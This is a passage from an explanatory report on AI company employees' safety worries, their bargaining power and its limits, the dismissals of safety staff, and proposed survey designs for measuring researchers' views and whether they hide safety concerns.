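The statement helped make "pacing" the industry's word for a slowdown, and Amodei used it in the title of his essay that September. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. By the end of November, the companies had made proposals but had not jointly slowed down.

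### Doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several researchers and employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

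Two dozen anonymous sources are enough to show that the disagreement exists inside both companies, but not what most of the staff think, partly because worried people have more reason to call a reporter. Some people at the companies favour keeping the most advanced models for internal use. This would prevent customers from misusing them, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which involved unreleased models. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

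The two companies described precautions they had already taken. OpenAI cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic cited delays in training a recent model while it improved security. By early December, neither had announced a change in response to the report.

### How much power employees have

AI companies compete hard for a small number of specialists, who can usually find another job quickly. This gives them bargaining power, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, a faster reversal than any customer or insurer is known to have forced on a leading AI company.

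However, the employees used this power to defend their chief executive against the body that was supposed to supervise him, and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that his departure endangered. Shares give employees a direct interest in the company's growth. If a six-month pause reduced the share price by 20 percent, an employee with $3 million in shares would lose $600,000 on paper. Wealth can also make employees more independent, because those who have already sold enough shares to live on are freer to object.

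Confidentiality is a further limit, because employees usually cannot prove a danger without revealing information the company considers secret. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They said the company was punishing them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence. The three also warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues, which could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

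Wang had also coined the term "pacing", NPR reports, so an employee can influence the whole industry's vocabulary and still lose her job.

Resignation is a weaker threat when only the most worried people use it. A company that loses ten cautious researchers may replace them with ten less cautious ones, leaving nobody to argue for the safeguard. Google showed that protesters are replaceable in April 2024, when it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. *Pacing the Frontier* states that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, they will need fewer of the specialists they now fear losing.

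Employees have had most success when many of them agreed on a specific demand and outsiders could see whether the company met it. For example, Google could end the Maven contract on a known date. The staff of an AI company would find it much harder to enforce a request for better monitoring, because most of them, and everyone outside, would have to take the managers' word that the monitoring had improved.

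### What matched surveys would add

A better survey would use the same questions for university and company researchers with similar specialities and seniority. It could include the 2007 question about whether respondents had changed their own work because of a danger. If company researchers had dropped projects as often as academics, that would be good evidence that researchers keep their professional norms when they move into industry, though the survey would also need a question about who made the decision.

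A survey would need about 390 respondents from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 50 percent. At a response rate of 5 percent, that would mean inviting about 7,800 company researchers, and those who replied might still be unrepresentative. A better approach would be to persuade several companies to let an independent body survey all their technical staff, with a promise to publish the results whatever they were.

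Following the same people over time would help to separate the explanations for the gap Pew found. Researchers could survey doctoral students before they looked for jobs, then again two and five years later. If the students who later joined companies were more trusting from the start, they chose employers that suited them. If they became more trusting only after joining, and similar students who stayed in universities did not, their employers probably changed their views.

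A list experiment could measure how much people hide. Half the respondents would see four harmless statements and report only how many were true of them. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have kept quiet about a safety concern at work." If the first group averaged 1.9 true statements and the second 2.2, about 30 percent of respondents had probably kept quiet, without any individual having to admit it. If only 10 percent of company researchers admitted it when asked directly, but the figure for academics was the same by both methods, fear of the employer would be a likely reason for the gap among company researchers.
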